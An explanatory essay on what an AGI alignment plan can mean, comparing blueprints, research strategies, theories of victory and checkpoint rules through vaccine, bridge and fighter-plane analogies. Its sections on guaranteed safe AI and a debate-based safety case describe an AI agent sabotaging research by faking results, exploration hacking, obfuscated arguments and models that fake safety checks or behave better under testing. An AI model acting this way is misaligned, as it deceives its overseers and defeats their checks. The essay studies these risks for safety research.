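# What it means to have a plan for aligning AGI: blueprints, research strategies, theories of victory and checkpoints

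## What is being asked for when people ask for an alignment plan?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is at least as capable as people at most intellectual work. Lawfare reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent writers on the dangers of AI, leave the term out of their book on the subject because people disagree so much about what it means. According to *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta AI have all said they want to build AI at or above the human level.

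Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. This is difficult because developers do not write a modern system's goals into it line by line. Whatever goals it has come out of its training. *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps* says that developers can grow and shape such a mind, but cannot specify what it will want or verify what it will do. If a system more capable than its makers ended up pursuing goals they did not intend, they might be unable to correct it or switch it off, and some researchers expect that to end in human extinction. People who fear this outcome often complain that nobody has a plan for preventing it.

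### The demand of June 2022

The best-known version of the complaint comes from Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the alignment problem. In June 2022 he published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which lists 43 reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone if we stay on the present course. Most of the items are about technical obstacles, but the last few are about the people working on them, and items 42 and 43 are about plans.

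Item 42 opens with the words "There's no plan." Yudkowsky writes that worlds that survive have a written plan for survival by this stage, that they had one several decades earlier, and that it is not secret. In our world, he says, every candidate plan has enormous holes that he could point out immediately. He adds that most organisations have no plan because he has not taken the time to yell at them personally, and that few even realise a pretend plan would make them look better.

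In item 43 he says that key people in a surviving world take real responsibility for finding the flaws in their own plans. In our world, he thinks, they consider it their job to propose solutions and somebody else's job to prove the solutions wrong. The surviving world also started earlier, and half the people who were going into string theory went into alignment instead and made progress. When somebody there raises a problem that might kill everyone later, colleagues answer with a plan for solving it or a reason why it should not arise, instead of shrugging and saying that experiments will have to settle the matter.

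Yudkowsky does not claim that a plan would be enough. He writes that many of the better worlds die anyway, because it is hard to solve such a problem on the first critical try, meaning the first time anyone operates a system capable enough that a failure of alignment could not be undone. He treats the lack of a plan partly as evidence that our civilisation does not take the danger seriously, since one that did would have produced a plan long ago.

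He also says he isn't asking for perfection. In the preamble to the list, he requires neither mathematical proof nor exact human values. He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out one decisive piece of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. So the holes he sees in every candidate plan are supposed to be failures to meet even this very forgiving standard.

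Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, quickly replied to the list, accepting about half of it and contesting most of the rest. The two items on plans have received less attention than the technical ones. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026), a reappraisal by a writer from outside the field, goes through the technical items one at a time but skips the closing part, describing it as paragraphs about the incompetence of other researchers and the impossibility of replacing Yudkowsky. That is a fair description of the tone, and Yudkowsky himself calls the items rants, but they also contain definite requirements. The plan must be written, public and decades old, it must survive a hostile first reading, and its owners must search harder than anyone else for its faults.

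MIRI's later version of the demand is milder. Rob Bensinger wrote a post on behalf of his colleagues Yudkowsky and Soares, praising OpenAI for having an alignment plan and publishing it. They disagreed with the plan, a variant of using relatively unaligned AI to help align AI, but they challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to produce and publish plans of their own. Such a plan could branch wherever a company expected to resolve an uncertainty later, and the company could leave sensitive parts vague. Nobody should expect events to follow the plan, but writing it makes a company state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice inconsistencies and see what else must change when an assumption does. On this view, a plan with a serious flaw is worth publishing, partly because somebody else may then find the flaw.

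By 2026 the demand for a plan had reached public report cards. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine AI companies. One of the index's six headings is existential safety, which includes an indicator named "Existential Safety Strategy". Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade under that heading, a D+. Google DeepMind received a D and the other six companies an F. These grades also cover monitoring and research, not only plans. The index did not accept deference to government as a strategy, and calls the reliance of Z.ai, a Chinese company, on government guidance "complete passivity".

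When the previous edition appeared, Euronews (2025) reported that independent analysts had found no company with a testable plan for keeping human control over highly capable AI. Testability is a further requirement, because a plan could be written, public, early and free of obvious holes, as Yudkowsky wanted, and still give nobody a way to find out whether it was working.

Meanwhile, people in the field talk about "the plan" as something they already had. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a post on the state of AI safety, begins with "the plan" as its author understood it in 2024. If the field had no candidate worth calling a plan in 2022 but had a plan in 2024, then probably either a great deal happened in between or people use the word to mean several different things.

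### Four things called a plan

Suppose a new virus is causing an epidemic, and a journalist asks the health ministry whether it has a plan. Officials could truthfully say yes and hand over any one of four documents, and the journalist would learn something quite different from each.

Suppose they hand over a vaccine's formula and manufacturing specification, which list the viral protein to use, the quantity in a dose, the additive that strengthens the immune response, the storage temperature and the purity tests for every batch. A competent manufacturer could make the vaccine from these documents alone, and a chemist could catch some kinds of mistake before any vaccine was made. This is a *blueprint*, a specification of the solution that is detailed enough to build from and to check before building.

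The closest thing to an alignment blueprint in *AGI Ruin* is an imaginary textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that turn out to work robustly in practice. Yudkowsky thinks people with that book could probably build an aligned superintelligence (a system well beyond human ability) in six months. He considers the problem lethal because people have to face it without the book, not because it is impossible in principle.

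If there is no vaccine yet, the ministry can only hand over a document about the search for one. The simplest such document is a *research agenda*, a list of questions or projects such as finding out which viral protein provokes lasting immunity, breeding an animal that catches the disease, and comparing three additives. A laboratory could work through this list for years, and nobody could tell from the list whether the work was going well. A *research strategy* adds the reasons for the agenda's order, the expected results, and rules for dropping or switching approaches. The ministry might put a killed-virus vaccine first, because manufacturers already know how to make those, and fund work on a protein vaccine with a smaller budget. It might expect vaccinated animals to resist infection within six months, and commit to moving the money to the protein vaccine if they do not.

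People in AI safety often blur the line between an agenda and a strategy. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took up the question "What is the plan?" in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023). His playbook consists of alignment research, standards and monitoring, successful but careful AI companies, and information security, with the advice to try a number of things and do more of whatever works. That is an agenda, wider than research, with one loose rule for shifting effort. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* says Anthropic does have a plan, and describes it as trying every available method on the company's models and hoping that this is enough by the time a model can start improving its successors. This is an outsider's unfriendly guess. If it were accurate, Anthropic would have an agenda but no strategy, since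 the plan specifies no result that would make the company change course.

Karnofsky avoided the word "plan" because to him it suggests that failure is nearly certain by default and that success depends on hitting several targets that nobody hits by accident, as in founding a company. He thought AI risk was different, with a fair chance of avoiding disaster even without much more effort and many separate ways to improve that chance. He also recognised that people who put the baseline odds of avoiding disaster very low would want something more like a plan. Some of the disagreement over whether a plan exists is therefore about how likely disaster is without one.

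A vaccine can end an epidemic only if enough people take it, and the officials may have in mind a third kind of document, a *theory of victory*. This is an account of how events could lead from the present to a state in which the danger has passed. Suppose that each infected person infects three others while nobody is immune. The epidemic shrinks once more than two thirds of the population are immune, because each case then causes fewer than one new case on average. If the vaccine blocks infection in nine of every ten people who take it, about three quarters of the population must be vaccinated. The theory of victory would cover who will make that many doses, how the doses will reach remote districts, what officials will do when people refuse, and how all this ends the outbreak.

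In AI governance, a "theory of victory" combines an endgame, meaning the end state to aim for, with a plausible and prescriptive strategy for achieving it, and should hold up across a range of possible futures. This is the research group Convergence Analysis's definition, as recorded by BlueDot Impact. The group's proposed endgame is "existential security", in which the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, instead uses the term "strategic visions" for high-level views about how to get through the transition to a world with powerful AI. Of the three dangers it considers, a complete solution to alignment would deal only with takeover by misaligned systems, leaving war arising from competition over AI and the concentration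 of power in a small group.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a recent theory of victory, tells a year-by-year story up to 2040 in which the United States makes only good choices and everyone else behaves naturally, including by obstructing the United States when they have reason to. More than a dozen supplements give the implementation details. The story is meant to give readers a minimum standard, so that when a politician makes a proposal about AI, they can ask whether it would lead to an outcome at least as good.

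The remaining document is the trial protocol. A few dozen volunteers receive the vaccine, then several hundred, then tens of thousands, some of whom get a dummy injection for comparison. Before the first injection, the researchers write down how many severe reactions will halt the trial and how much protection will justify approval. They also name an independent board that will see the data and decide. The protocol is a *checkpoint procedure*, which sets in advance what evidence will lead to proceeding, pausing or stopping, and who decides.

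Karnofsky sketches an admittedly crude rule of this kind for AI. If a system seems to have all the capabilities it would need to copy itself and keep running on its own in the outside world, its developer may neither deploy it nor scale up significantly without strong assurances of security and alignment. Outside specialists would test the security by trying to break in, and the developer would have to explain publicly why it believed the system was aligned. Several AI companies said in 2026 that they would support a pause under certain conditions, but they have not set out a procedure for stopping. The Future of Life Institute objects that their proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

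### Having one without the others

A ministry facing an epidemic would want all four documents, but any one can exist without the others. If the ministry inherited a sound formula from a laboratory that had closed, it would have a blueprint but no research under way, no trials arranged and no idea how to distribute the vaccine. A research team can have an excellent strategy for finding a formula it doesn't have yet, and may leave distribution and trial rules to other people.

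The route out of the epidemic may not require a vaccine, since quarantine and contact tracing can end some outbreaks. If it does, officials can work out the required coverage before anyone has invented the vaccine. A regulator can also keep rules for vaccine trials in place for years without a candidate to test.

One good document doesn't make the others good either. A strict protocol can stop bad vaccines without producing a good one, and a flawless formula does little against an epidemic if most people refuse the injection. So when someone says the ministry "has no plan", we learn very little until we know which document is missing. The same is true of AI. A critic who has found no blueprint for alignment doesn't yet know whether anybody has a research strategy or a rule for when to stop.

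This raises the questions of what people can reasonably require each kind of plan to contain, given what anyone could know when it was written, and whether Yudkowsky was asking for one kind or several in June 2022. He wrote of a plan for how to survive in one item and of "solution plans" for particular lethal problems in the next, and he did not specify which kind had to be free of gaping holes.

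## What must a blueprint contain, and when can one be demanded?

A blueprint has four parts. The requirement is what the finished thing must do and must never do. The design is a description detailed enough for somebody else to build from. The assumptions cover the environment in which the thing will operate. The argument shows that the design will meet the requirement in that environment.

Suppose a town wants a footbridge ten metres long and two metres wide that can hold a dense crowd, weighing about 5 kilonewtons per square metre (roughly half a tonne), without bending permanently. The designer proposes a deck on two steel beams, and assumes that no crowd will be heavier, that the steel will be of the right grade and that the banks won't move. Ignoring the bridge's own weight, each beam carries 5 kilonewtons per metre. For a beam supported at each end, the greatest bending moment (the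 turning effect that bends the beam) is wL²/8, where w is the load per metre and L is the length. This gives 5 × 10² ÷ 8 = 62.5 kilonewton-metres. If the beam's section modulus, a measure of how well its shape resists bending, is 500 cubic centimetres, the stress in the steel is 125 megapascals. Ordinary structural steel starts to deform permanently at about 250 megapascals, so the design meets the requirement with a safety factor of about two.

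A second engineer could find a mistake in this plan before anyone cuts steel, because beam theory predicts how a bridge will behave from a drawing of it. Without the theory, the town could have the same drawing but would need to load the finished bridge to find out whether it holds. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut failures to under 0.4% per decade.

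For an AI system, the requirement might be that it never deceives its developers or tries to escape their control. The design would cover the network, the training data, the training procedure and the safeguards around the finished system. The assumptions would cover its users, its hardware and the other AI systems it meets. The argument would need a theory that predicts from the training data and procedure how the system will behave, even in situations that never came up in training, much as the beam formula predicts how steel will behave. Researchers have begun to develop a theory of how trained networks generalise, but it cannot yet support such an argument. Developers mostly find out what a system does by testing it, and tests miss things. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safety precautions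 within a day.

### Why nobody designs in that order

The four parts are in a sensible order, but people seldom do the work in that order. The classic account of why is *A rational design process*, by the software engineers Parnas and Clements (1986). They thought that no one had ever derived a system from a statement of requirements the way mathematicians derive theorems from axioms, and that probably no one ever would, although many people in their field wanted to.

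They give seven reasons. Customers do not know exactly what they want. Designers learn many of the facts they need only while building, and some of those facts invalidate earlier decisions. People cannot keep all the details in mind at once, and they make mistakes even when they can. Outside circumstances change. Designers start with favourite ideas unrelated to the requirements, and managers press them to reuse software from other projects to save money.

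Parnas and Clements advise teams to fake the ideal process by writing the documents it would have produced, as nearly as possible in the ideal order. Where information is missing, the team marks the gap where it belongs and carries on, expecting that part to change. When someone finds an error, the team corrects it in every later document too. Parnas and Clements compare this with the way mathematicians work. Mathematicians often find a first proof through a tortured search, but they publish a cleaner one because readers want to know whether the theorem is true and don't need to relive the search. Parnas and Clements add only a record of every alternative the team rejected, with the reasons, to the ideal documents.

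The result is worth having because reviewers, testers and later maintainers all need it. A requirements document for the software of the A-7E, a US Navy aircraft, was still in use years after the software went into service, and testers used it to choose their tests.

So a critic cannot fairly complain that a research group has no finished blueprint at the start, or that its final blueprint gives a tidied account of how the work went. The critic can ask to see the blueprint before anybody relies on the system, and can ask the group to mark the gaps in the meantime. Parnas and Clements fake the history of the design, but their design documents still include a verification, an argument that programs with the stated properties would meet the specification. A developer who trained a system by trial and error, and afterwards wrote up a neat requirement, design and list of assumptions, would still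 lack that argument.

The requirement is also hard to write. By one test, a requirements document is complete if any product that satisfied every statement in it would be acceptable. "Never state a falsehood" fails this test because a system can mislead people with true statements. The forgiving standard in *AGI Ruin* would make the requirement easier to write, since a system built for a single piece of engineering needs a much shorter one than a system that must be good for everybody in every situation.

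### Guaranteed Safe AI

Two proposals come closer to a blueprint than most work on alignment. The more ambitious is the family of approaches that Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI. It has three components, which correspond to a blueprint's assumptions, requirement and argument. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it fails to under the same condition.

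The design can be almost anything. If the verifier can establish that an output is safe, it does not matter how the developers produced the AI system or whether anyone understands its inner workings. This is a clever feature, because it means the proposal does not need the missing theory of training. One of the paper's examples is translating a program from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and to contain none of the security flaws on a list. The world model covers the program's possible inputs and what an attacker can do. A large language model writes the translation, but nobody has to trust the language model, because the proof is about the program.

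Later examples in the list are less definite, and they name components that somebody would still have to write. The specification for a household robot includes ensuring that no harm comes to humans, and the world model for a medical adviser includes a model of the human body.

Harm is the hardest of them to specify. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, developers would need a formal definition of harm and a world model detailed enough to predict what happens to people who follow the advice. They might instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn against using easier proxies for harm, because a measure that normally tracks harm well may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it.

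The world model has to include people. The paper expresses doubt that anyone could make a model of human behaviour both understandable and highly accurate, and says such a model would itself be an AGI. It proposes instead that the model allow a range of human behaviour and that the system be required to be safe whatever people do within that range. This is sound, but the wider the range, the fewer useful actions the verifier can approve.

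They grade verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read and check. They want level 8 or above, which today takes a lot of specialist labour even for simple properties of ordinary software. They hope AI systems that know only mathematics and computer science can do much of that work.

A proof of this kind is also only as reliable as its world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, the paper gives (1 − ε)ⁿ as the minimum probability that a system proved safe over n steps will be safe in reality. Over a thousand steps, that minimum is 99.9% with an error rate of one in a million, but only about 37% with one in a thousand.

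Sceptics say that the world is too complicated to model adequately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that if an AI system can plan well enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. I think the first reply is right, but the second shows only that a good model could exist inside a machine. People would still have to extract it in a form they could audit.

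The main attempt to build the machinery has been *Safeguarded AI*, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its Technical Area 2 was to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the machine learning that a general workflow would need. Up to five teams had three and a half months to write full proposals, and then ARIA cancelled the competition. ARIA (2025) explained in November that Dalrymple, who then led the programme, had come to think that probably no team would win, because a dedicated team now seemed much less valuable. He expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon without the programme's help, judging from the last four or five frontier models.

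So the agency's reason for stopping was not that the idea had failed. ARIA moved its effort to Technical Area 1 to turn the programme's tools into open infrastructure, and expected to start with applications in cybersecurity and microelectronics. The next director, Ammann, set out the revised thinking in *Safeguarded AI*, a second version of the programme's thesis. The choice of applications makes sense because engineers already know how to write formal specifications for programs and chips. It also means that better AI may supply the verifier well before anyone has a specification of harm or an auditable model of human beings.

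### A safety case with empty boxes

The other proposal is narrower and more detailed. It is a sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. They call their argument a sketch because many details are hypothetical and much of the evidence does not exist yet. It relies mainly on a theory about a training method, whereas most earlier sketches relied on tests of a system's abilities or on outside controls. It is therefore an attempt to fill the gap that keeps alignment from having blueprints.

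The training method is debate, in which two AI systems argue about the answer to a question and are rewarded according to the verdict of a judge, either a human or a model imitating one. The hope is that lying will not win against an equally clever opponent. Once deployed, the agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection, perhaps for twelve hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The argument that this arrangement is safe has four claims.

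The opening claim is that training has worked, meaning that the debaters have reached an approximate equilibrium, where neither could do much better by changing its way of playing. Computers can solve some simpler games quickly, which gives Buhl and colleagues weak evidence that training could get there in a reasonable time. Their chief worry is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain good moves so that training cannot reinforce them. For instance, a debater might never use a particular counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. The safety case therefore needs an "exploration guarantee", which is evidence that the models are not passing up large rewards in this way, but nobody knows how to provide one. The sketch suggests several lines of research, such as training another model to predict how much reward the debaters could still gain by exploring, or deliberately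 building models that hack exploration so that researchers can test countermeasures on them. Buhl and colleagues say that even their judgment that exploration hacking is the main danger is mostly a hunch, and they leave the box for its evidence blank in their diagram.

The next claim is that debaters who play well give correct answers, apart from a small fraction of errors. People cannot check this directly, because debate is meant for questions whose answers they cannot check. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an imaginary procedure in which a judge rules on every possible line of argument and counterargument, which would take far too long to run. A debate follows only one of these lines, much as a single game of Go is only one of the possible games but still gives evidence of who is the better player.

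This comparison can fail in several places. A dishonest debater might use an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a flaw that neither side has enough computation to find. The authors hope that a newer form of debate solves this. One debater, the prover, breaks its case into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, assigns them probabilities. This works only if small changes in the probabilities do not change the final answer. The authors call this condition stability, have no evidence for it yet, and leave another box blank. Finding a version of debate that does not need stability therefore becomes a separate project. Human judges may also make systematic errors, which training would not average out, and the authors expect dealing with these errors to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They propose measuring how often people judge correctly in fields such as mathematics, where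 someone can check the answer, but the results may not carry over to fields where nobody can.

The claim about deployment is that the agent's error rate stays low while it works. For this, the sketch relies on continued training, with debates about what the agent is doing and frequent updates to the model. The remaining claim is that a low error rate is good enough, because sabotage would take many bad actions. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and at most one in a thousand is bad, so it takes no more than ten bad actions. The company is safe if effective sabotage takes fifty, but the argument fails if it takes five. The number needed may also fall as the agent becomes more capable, and the agent must not be able to coordinate across runs. Both points need further work on what an agent could do with a handful of errors.

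The last two claims fail in what Buhl and colleagues call high-stakes contexts, where even a few errors can do enormous harm. Continued training doesn't help if the first serious mistake leaves no chance to correct it. A critical try is a high-stakes context, so the sketch does not cover it. Buhl and colleagues say their argument is not strong with current techniques. They hope that early AGI systems, in careful conditions, could count as low-stakes and do useful alignment research before anyone builds the dangerous ones.

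*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper by safety engineers, makes a different complaint, that alignment safety cases have borrowed the name of an established practice without enough of its substance. Older industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas work on alignment has tended to produce justifications once a system exists. The complaint applies less to the debate sketch than to most, because Buhl and colleagues wrote it before anyone had built such a system, and it has already shaped what people work on by becoming the basis of the alignment section of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda.

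### Theory before design

People in the field sometimes divide research agendas into blueprint-driven and component-driven ones. A blueprint-driven agenda starts from an overall structure for the solution and looks for parts to fit it. The usual example is MIRI's work on agent foundations, the basic mathematics of reasoning and goals. A component-driven agenda starts from existing parts and develops new ones that work with them, which fairly describes the approach at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. This division differs from the one between conceptual and empirical research. Shard theory, an account of how training shapes a system's values, looks conceptual, but it is component-driven because its supporters are developing pieces to fit existing methods.

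A blueprint-driven agenda need not have a blueprint that anyone could build from, so the name is a little misleading. MIRI did not claim to have one, and in 2018 Yudkowsky explained why in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue on MIRI's website. It is set in a world with aeroplanes but without Newton's physics or calculus. Beth works at a mathematics institute that worries about aiming rockets. Alfonso thinks her institute should be helping to design fins, or looking at the Moon through telescopes. But nobody can say where to point a rocket so that it reaches the Moon, and Beth's colleagues suspect that pointing it at the Moon is wrong.

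So they ask how fast an ideal cannon would have to fire a cannonball, on a perfectly round Earth without air, for the ball to circle the planet forever. Alfonso objects that nobody will go to space in a cannonball. Beth agrees, but says he is assuming too direct a connection between her mathematics and a rocket design. She argues that anyone who could land on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. She thinks people have to become less confused about such questions before they can give an engineer useful advice.

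In 2018, one of the field's leading pessimists thought that basic theory had to come before any design, but he did not expect theory to bring certainty. Beth accepts that a pilot will have to steer, and she would give even a very solid proposal only about an 85% chance of working in the best conditions. She asks Alfonso to sketch how a simplified version of his rocket would move, precisely enough that he can't say he meant something else whenever someone finds a flaw. Without such a sketch, she puts his chances at roughly zero.

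An analogy can only illustrate this view, and the dialogue offers little to persuade a reader who doubts that alignment lacks a basic theory like Newton's. Dalrymple's bridge analogy suggests another possibility, since people built many bridges before they had good theory, and most stayed up. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* moves the would-be astronauts back to the year 1400, when they would lack chemistry, precision engineering and the practice of systematic science as well as the mathematics. In that version, nobody can be sure which missing piece comes first, and it is reasonable to work on theory and engineering together. Yudkowsky and Soares have since stopped focusing on alignment research, because they felt that their efforts had failed and knew of no new direction that looked promising enough.

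### Demanding a blueprint without the theory

If no one had beam theory, it would be unreasonable to blame the town's engineer for not supplying the calculation, but still sensible to keep a crowd off the bridge. Similarly, while the theory behind an alignment blueprint is missing, people can't reasonably require one from alignment researchers, but they can require one from a company that proposes to operate a system whose failure would be irreversible. If the company can't produce it, that is a reason not to build the system. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar argument, that developers should bear the burden of demonstrating safety above some threshold of risk or capability.

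How much the lack of a full blueprint counts against building a system depends on whether other evidence could replace the blueprint. For many products, it can. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that it fails less than three times per million miles, even without a theory of its neural network. But this holds only if conditions stay the same, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers might start driving more aggressively around such cars. It also assumes that the car does not behave better because it is being tested, whereas a sufficiently capable AI system might recognise a test and behave better during it. Buhl and colleagues are more hopeful about combining imperfect evidence, and suggest that several independent arguments could together make a decent safety case even if each has flaws. On their view, the lack of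 a full blueprint would be a strong reason not to build, but not a decisive one.

The reply also doesn't justify stopping all work on AI until the blueprint is ready. Parnas and Clements observed that designers discover many of the facts they need while building, and Buhl and colleagues want to use AI systems for the research that would fill the gaps in their own argument. A ban that covered those systems would remove one way people might develop a blueprint. A blueprint should instead be required before the critical try, though it is difficult to decide in advance which try that is.

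Until then, a critic can reasonably hold people to Beth's standard, a sketch definite enough to be wrong. The debate safety case meets it fairly well. Evidence that debaters can hide good moves from every known check, or that small changes in probability often reverse the outcome, would weaken the case, and both possibilities are listed in the case as weak points.

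## What can be required of a research strategy when the solution is unknown?

A research strategy cannot specify the solution that the research is meant to find, because researchers who could specify it would already have a blueprint. So it is as unfair to reject an alignment strategy merely because it doesn't explain how to align an AGI as it would be to reject a search for a vaccine because nobody has the formula yet.

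Researchers can still plan how to search for an unknown solution. Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, used about fifty case studies of military projects to compare building a bridge with developing a fighter plane. Bridge builders mostly apply information they already have and seldom need to redesign the bridge halfway through, while developers of an ambitious aircraft have to learn as they go. Of the six fighters Klein studied, four ended up with different engines than planned, five needed extensive changes to the airframe, and only one kept both its planned parts and its planned role.

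Klein concluded that developers should plan what to learn first. If $15 or $20 million of early work can remove much of the uncertainty about a $100 million project, it makes sense to do that work before choosing a design. He compared this with solving a crime, where the detective tries to eliminate suspects quickly and cheaply. With jet engines, for example, testing a preliminary model cost $5 to $15 million and predicted an engine's performance much better than a design study could, although serious problems might still turn up after $150 million had been spent.

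An alignment strategy can therefore specify five things in advance: the central difficulty (whatever has kept people from solving the problem so far); why each project bears on that difficulty; what intermediate results the researchers expect, and by when; which results would count against the approach; and a rule for what to do if those results appear. The health ministry's research strategy included the last three, although the ministry had no vaccine formula.

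### The Heilmeier questions

Research funders already have a standard of this kind. George Heilmeier, who ran the US defence research agency DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wrote eight questions that the agency still uses to judge proposed programmes. In DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, they are roughly as follows:

1. What is the goal, in plain language?
2. How do people handle the problem now, and where do their methods fall short?
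3. What sets this approach apart, and why should it succeed?
4. Who would care if it worked, and what would change?
5. What could go wrong?
6. How much money does it need?
7. When should it be finished?
8. Which mid-term and final "exams" will show whether it is working?

An alignment researcher can answer all eight questions without having a solution. The third question is why the approach should succeed, and answering it requires much less than demonstrating that it will.

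The eighth question is the hardest for alignment. A jet engine's final exam is a flight, and engineers can repair the engine if it does badly. For a system too capable to correct, the final exam might be the critical try. Researchers therefore have to rely more on the mid-term exams and explain why passing them is evidence about the final. Klein described projects in which people learn almost nothing until they have spent the whole budget, but he thought they were rare. Much of the dispute about alignment is over whether it is one of these projects.

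The questions also leave out what researchers will do if they fail a mid-term exam. An outside funder can respond to a failure by withdrawing the money, but a company that pays for its own alignment research has to write its own rule for what happens next.

### Does the research address the hard part?

A team could answer all eight questions well and still be working on an easy part of the problem. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022), Soares asked whether various then-current proposals dealt with the difficulty he considered central, which he calls the *sharp left turn*. In this scenario, an AI system becomes generally capable, and its abilities start working in many areas it was not trained for. Its alignment does not generalise equally well, and properties that held before the turn are likely to break.

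For instance, developers might train a system to be honest about the code it writes, where they can check its answers. Suppose the system then becomes good at biology, finance and persuasion more or less at once. Its abilities carry over, but its honesty may have depended on someone checking. A proposal passes Soares's test only if its supporters can explain how it would address this problem. A method that makes current chatbots less likely to flatter users could be useful and still fail the test.

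This test is useful because a strategy can't pass it just by producing many results. But it relies on the examiner being right about what is hard. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* objects that there has been no sudden jump in ability, even though companies already use AI heavily in AI research. It adds that developers only need their methods to survive the small step from each model to the next. A commenter replied that danger can jump even when ability rises smoothly. Several models in a row could pass every safety check, and then a slightly better one could be the first able to fake them. If the commenter is right, the smooth progress so far is weak evidence that the methods will survive the next step.

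It is fair to ask researchers what they think the central difficulty is, even if they disagree with Soares about it, and to ask them to explain either why the sharp left turn won't happen or who else is dealing with it.

### Several approaches at once

When nobody knows which approach will work, an obvious response is to try several. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) argued that this makes most sense when the advance sought is large, when nobody knows which alternative is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) goes through a worked example from an article Nelson published in 1961.

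An air force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, after which test flights show whether the design is good or poor. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + (0.4 × 50) + (0.6 × 100) = $90 million, and the expected time is 58 months. With two prototypes built at the same time, the chance that both are poor is only 36%, so the expected cost falls to 20 + (0.64 × 50) + (0.36 × 100) = $88 million, and the expected time falls to about 51 months. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best.

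Scherer objects that the example ignores the option of trying designs one at a time. An air force that built up to three prototypes in turn, dropping each poor design before starting the next, would expect to spend only about $80 million but would wait almost 66 months. So parallel work mainly saves time. He finds that it makes sense to support more approaches when success is worth more and when each approach is less likely to succeed. Both conditions seem to hold for alignment, and nobody knows how much time is left to solve it.

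The number of approaches can be misleading. Suppose there are five approaches to alignment, each with an independent 20% chance of working. The chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one works is about 67%.

Now suppose that all five approaches depend on one assumption, such as that a model's reasoning reveals its intentions, and that this assumption is 50% likely to be true. If it is true, each approach has a 40% chance of working, and if it is false, none of them works. Each approach still has a 20% chance overall, as before, but the chance that at least one works is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or 46%. Adding a sixth such approach raises this only to 48%, and adding more can never raise it above 50%. Replacing one of the original five with an approach that has the same 20% chance but doesn't need the assumption raises it from 46% to 55%. A research strategy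 should therefore list the assumptions its projects share, since a funder who sees only five projects cannot tell whether the chance that at least one works is nearer 67% or 46%.

The fighter example also depends on test flights to show which design works. If nobody could tell which of five approaches had worked, a company would have to pick one blindly, and its chance of success would go back to 20%. Some work may not divide between teams. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, an essay by a critic of Anthropic, asks whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of research in which each step depends on the one before. If it does, five teams starting today would save much less time than the fighter example suggests.

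### Wentworth's *The Plan*

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, published his strategy, *The Plan*, in December 2021 and has updated it yearly, so outsiders can see what he expected and what he changed. In the first version, he proposed to resolve basic confusions about what an agent is, then build an AI that correctly learns human values and pursues them. He gave this a better than even chance of working in time, guessing that AGI was 10 to 15 years away.

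In the 2022 update, he wrote that he had privately expected the work to take about eight years, three for the core theory and five for putting it into practice, and he judged that it was on schedule. He also stopped aiming directly at human values and planned to find out which goals an AI's own internal concepts can naturally express, then choose among those. By 2023 the plan was to understand agents and their concepts well enough to read a network's internals reliably, find a suitable goal among its concepts, and point the AI's planning at that goal. Later updates have kept fairly closely to that version.

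Wentworth says he works on what he calls robust bottlenecks, problems that have to be solved on most of the routes to success he can think of, and isn't trying to make this exact sequence happen. This is a good explanation of why he chose these projects over others. He names a central difficulty, connects his work to it, gives dates and explains his changes of mind. Soares gave him partial credit in 2022, because he thought mastering the format in which minds store concepts would be a real attempt at the hard part, but that Wentworth was mostly working on something else.

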